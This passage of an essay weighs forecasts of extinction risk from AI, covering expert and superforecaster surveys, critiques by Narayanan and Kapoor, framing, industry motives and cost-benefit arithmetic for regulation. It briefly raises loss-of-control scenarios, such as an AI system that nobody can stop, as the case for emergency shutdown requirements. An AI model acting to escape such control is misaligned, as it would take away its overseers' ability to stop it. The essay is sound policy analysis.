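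Agreement among forecasters wouldn't prove much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered one of AI Impacts' survey questions. Human researchers had given answers from 0% to 100%, but the models' median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably learned from much the same writing about AI, in which 10% is a popular figure, so their 241 answers may be little better as evidence than a single answer. People who read each other's estimates can converge in the same way.

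### From fear to number and back

Narayanan and Kapoor want to "cut the charade of quantification." Their harshest charge is that experts turn vague fears into numbers that look precise, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They would reserve the word "optimist" for a figure about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%.

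Most framing devices exist to make the second of these conversions. Someone who hears that AI is like a plane with a 10% chance of crashing remembers the fear and probably forgets how the survey arrived at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to every comparison, though. They call the Center for AI Safety's statement "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagree with it. The statement compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war without giving a number, so readers can't mistake it for a measurement.

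They also argue that, in a democracy, a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from publishing the inner workings of their AI models, for example, researchers and small firms that rely on free models would lose out, and telling them that "a panel of forecasters said 3%" wouldn't explain why.

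This argument is persuasive about policies that rest on the probability estimate alone. It is less persuasive as a reason to leave AI companies unrestricted, because reasonable people can also reject the belief that the risk is negligible, and they are exposed to whatever the companies build. A government can also give reasons other than a forecast, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which citizens can check for themselves.

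### Their position since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't withdrawn the argument, but they now spend more time on a different one. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet rather than as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates this view and announces a book for 2027.

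In May 2026 they wrote again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, this time about whether AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They accept that people will misuse AI and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Their main objection is that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so a government that tried to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would need ever harsher controls.

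That objection doesn't depend on whether extinction forecasts are reliable. It would apply even if everyone agreed on 10%.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is right "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He added that he wasn't very worried about self-improving AI. But his reassurance is conditional, much like LEAP's forecasts, and an official would want to know how likely a discontinuity is.

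After Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% that September, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay that didn't respond to it directly. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that they rejected both the fatalism of the AI safety community and the dismissiveness of cybersecurity specialists. They argued that aligning AI with human intentions isn't enough without outside monitoring, AI-assisted defences and plans for recovering from attacks.

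### Every policy bets on something

Katja Grace, who runs the survey of AI researchers, agrees that the forecasts aren't highly reliable. Writing for AI Impacts, she says most individual respondents must be quite wrong because their answers vary so much. But she argues that a government can't avoid guessing, since rushing or regulating a technology means betting on how large the benefits and harms will be. She prefers the stated guesses of many well-informed people to the unstated guess of whichever official decides. She doesn't want anyone to act on the exact figures, and thinks an urgent, more thorough study is often the better response.

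A treasury that gives $100 million to asteroid defence and $10 million to AI safety has made a judgment about the two dangers, even if it never writes down any probabilities. Writing them down lets other people see the judgment, argue with it and notice when it changes. Words that officials use instead, such as "negligible", are also claims about probability, but they are vaguer than numbers and no better founded.

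Forecasts of fairly unusual events can be informative too. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022. Russia invaded 13 days later, after some commentators had confidently ruled it out. However, those users could watch troop movements, and invasions have happened often enough to provide a reference class.

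Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to make forecasts themselves, such as that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A reader commenting on the essay reasonably asks how they can know this if such risks are so hard to estimate. They could reply that it is easier to judge whether a policy raises or lowers the risk than to estimate the risk's size, but opponents who think restrictions lower it could use the same argument.

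Doubt about a forecast isn't a reason to treat the risk as small. Suppose an official is 90% sure that the sceptics are right and the risk is 0.01%, and gives a 10% chance to the view that it is 5%. Her overall probability is

(0.9 × 0.01%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.509%,

about 50 times the sceptics' figure, even though she almost entirely agrees with them.

Doubt isn't a reason to treat the risk as large either. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so trying to be humble has made his answer 700 times too high. The official's 10% might be the same mistake. If she gave every alarming theory a 10% chance of being right, she would soon have a long list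 of catastrophes to prevent.

Whether the official is more like Ed depends on why she takes the worried experts seriously. If she has heard only that they are worried, her 10% is arbitrary. If she has looked at their arguments and at how AI systems behave in tests, she has some grounds for it, though not enough to tell 5% from 15%.

### What a comparison adds to a disputed number

Comparing a forecast with a nuclear or aviation safety target makes a guess look like an engineering measurement. The tournament's median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, which is about 0.04% a year, or 39,000 times Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million. But the lower-quartile expert's forecast is about 3,200 times the limit and the upper-quartile expert's is about 160,000 times, so a speaker who gives only the middle number hides that disagreement. Expected deaths have the same weakness,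 because at today's population the forecasts from the middle half of the experts imply anything from 21 million to a billion deaths.

Someone who quotes a range instead still has to choose which end to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a regulator can use the upper end of an estimate to be cautious, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary rules. The evidence doesn't dictate either choice, though both are defensible. A campaigner who compares the 12% with a plane crash has already chosen for the listener.

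These comparisons also leave out AI's benefits and the drawbacks of acting. The forecasts themselves include a guess about what governments will do. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone were certain that a space agency would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Similarly, a forecaster might give a low probability of AI catastrophe because they think AI is harmless, or because they expect strict laws.

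Conditional forecasts have an advantage here because part of the forecast can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, since milestones occur often enough to show who predicts them well. With a forecast like LEAP's, an official can check the experts' record on the speed of progress and focus her doubts on the step from rapid progress to catastrophe.

### Probability and confidence

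A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a foreign election with two candidates might also give each one a 50% chance, but she should be far less confident in that estimate, and one good opinion poll could change it completely.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that officials need to hear how confident analysts are in a probability estimate, separately from the estimate itself. They divide this confidence into how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them, which seems right.

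The possibility of new information matters most to an official deciding whether to wait. If a test next year could move an estimate from 5% to either 0.5% or 20%, there is a good case for paying for the test before passing an expensive law. If nothing short of a disaster could move the estimate, waiting gains little. Evidence on whether estimates of AI risk move is mixed. The tournament changed few minds, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his estimate had risen from about 20% to more than 80% in two years, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*.

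Risk specialists give similar advice. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a range, such as 25% to 50% instead of 40%, and describing the knowledge behind it and how strong that knowledge is. A few AI researchers have done something like this. When asked in 2011 about the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

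A fair statement of LEAP's 2050 forecast might read:

The median expert on one panel sees a 5% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 if it equals the best humans by 2030, and a 1% chance if progress is slow. These figures are judgments, unsupported by past cases or tested theory. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The forecasts don't cover how much any particular law would help.

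That takes under a minute to read aloud, so it would fit into a 45-minute meeting. A speaker could then use the plane comparison, and the listener would know what kind of number it illustrates. The extra detail may well make the message less alarming, which would mean that some of the alarm came from not knowing how uncertain the forecasts are.

### Who benefits from the alarm

Some critics think the extinction debate is misleading however carefully people present the probabilities, because it serves AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a piece for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI executives with the cigarette executives who met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives do the opposite by talking up dangers that don't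 exist yet, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In March 2023, while politicians were negotiating it, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, and none of them paused. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised voluntary rules that American companies had written. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

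The sequence suggests, but doesn't show, that the warnings weakened the law. Companies that feared losing money had plenty of other arguments. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the "corporate PR stunt" account is "demonstrably false", because people worried about extinction decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In his testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thinks they are mostly frightened of what they are building and want somebody to step in.

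Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. The headline experiments found no consistent sign that ordinary readers are distracted in this way, but they couldn't measure the effect on ministers' time.

A warning can also benefit the person who gives it and still be true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, suspect the executives' motives but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. An official can learn more from what a speaker asks for. A company that wants weak rules gains from a vague warning followed by a promise to be careful, but not from a comparison with nuclear safety that ends in a demand for binding limits on its own products.

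### Too modest, or too often

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposite complaint in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, where they object to people in Silicon Valley trading p(doom) figures "a bit like baseball cards". They think the habit makes people forget, when they say 5% at a party, that they are talking about the deaths of everyone they know. They also fear that a high figure can be self-fulfilling, because people may wrongly take it to mean that nobody can prevent a disaster and give up trying.

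Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the experts' figures are accurate, and want the public to read them only as a sign that people throughout the field see an emergency. So they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the exact numbers do more harm than good, although Narayanan and Kapoor think the numbers make the danger look too large, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they make people too calm about it.

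If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a briefing built on LEAP's 5% is far too reassuring. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance of doom at 70% in 2023 and called anything below about 20% very unreasonable. Someone with his views can still accept the 5% for the sake of argument, to show that even a much lower figure calls for action. But an official may then remember 5% as the worried side's highest estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares base their claim about the dulled response on an impression, not data.

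Repeated warnings might also wear out their audience. In *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalled that more than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but that the public then moved on and used AI to plan children's birthday parties. When Jacob Coxon resigned six months after that piece appeared, Forlini (2026), who reports on AI daily, described his warning as "another doomsday AI post" that left people unsure what to do.

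The public's reaction doesn't fit this theory well, because people are still paying attention even if they are tired of hearing about the risk. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's warning with four earlier alarms and found that none of those had brought such a quick response from both parties. The share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction has also kept rising.

People who warn of a small chance of catastrophe can lose credibility later even if their estimate is right. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10%, there would be a 90% chance that no such catastrophe happened within the decade, and many people would then say he had been wrong. Someone who correctly gave five independent 10% warnings would have a 59% chance of seeing none come true. Vivid framings probably make this worse, since people who have pictured a plane crash are likely to remember the warning as a prediction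 that the plane would crash.

### Policies that don't need an agreed number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Most of their examples come under resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and checking orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can easily buy the parts of a dangerous virus. These measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless, because they also protect against criminals and terrorists. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of that essay, notes that they also consider reducing uncertainty a policy goal, for instance by funding research on AI's risks.

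This approach doesn't require a p(doom) estimate, and people who disagree about extinction can support it together. But a policy can be worthwhile at any level of risk and still fall far short at a high one. The same commenter asks whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is *high*. Better hospital security would help against a hacker who uses AI, but it might do very little against a system far more capable than the people defending the hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is coming, but their doubt is also a guess about the future.

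Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, for situations where nobody can put a probability on an outcome. One response is maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Cass Sunstein, who named probability neglect, thinks maximin would be foolish as a general rule, since it would forbid crossing the road. But he has argued that it can make sense under Knightian uncertainty when one option has a far worse possible outcome than the others and avoiding it isn't extremely costly. *Dark Speculation* (2025) cites his more recent argument that regulators have to allow for uncertainty that will never go away. It adds that the problem is harder with AI, because people can't even list everything that might go wrong.

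The rule gives a clear answer on a small precaution, such as requiring data centres to have an emergency shutdown. At worst, the requirement wastes money, whereas the worst case without it is an AI system that nobody can stop. The rule helps much less with a ban on advanced AI, because a ban has terrible worst cases too. A rival country might build the technology alone, or a pandemic might arrive that AI would have helped to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that extinction is worse than either, to which Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a ban might make extinction more likely.

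Simple arithmetic shows which policies depend on the disputed probability. Suppose a law removes a hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone, and each of 330 million American lives is worth $10 million. If the law costs the country $500 billion, it pays for itself only if the risk is above about 1.5%. The tournament's median AI expert, at 3%, would support it, and at least three-quarters of the superforecasters would not. If the law costs $5 billion, it pays for itself at any risk above about 0.015%, the level that Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic, and the median forecasters in both groups would support it. The "hundredth" is also a guess, and if the true reduction is a hundredth of that size, even the $5 billion law pays for itself only if the risk is above about 1.5%.
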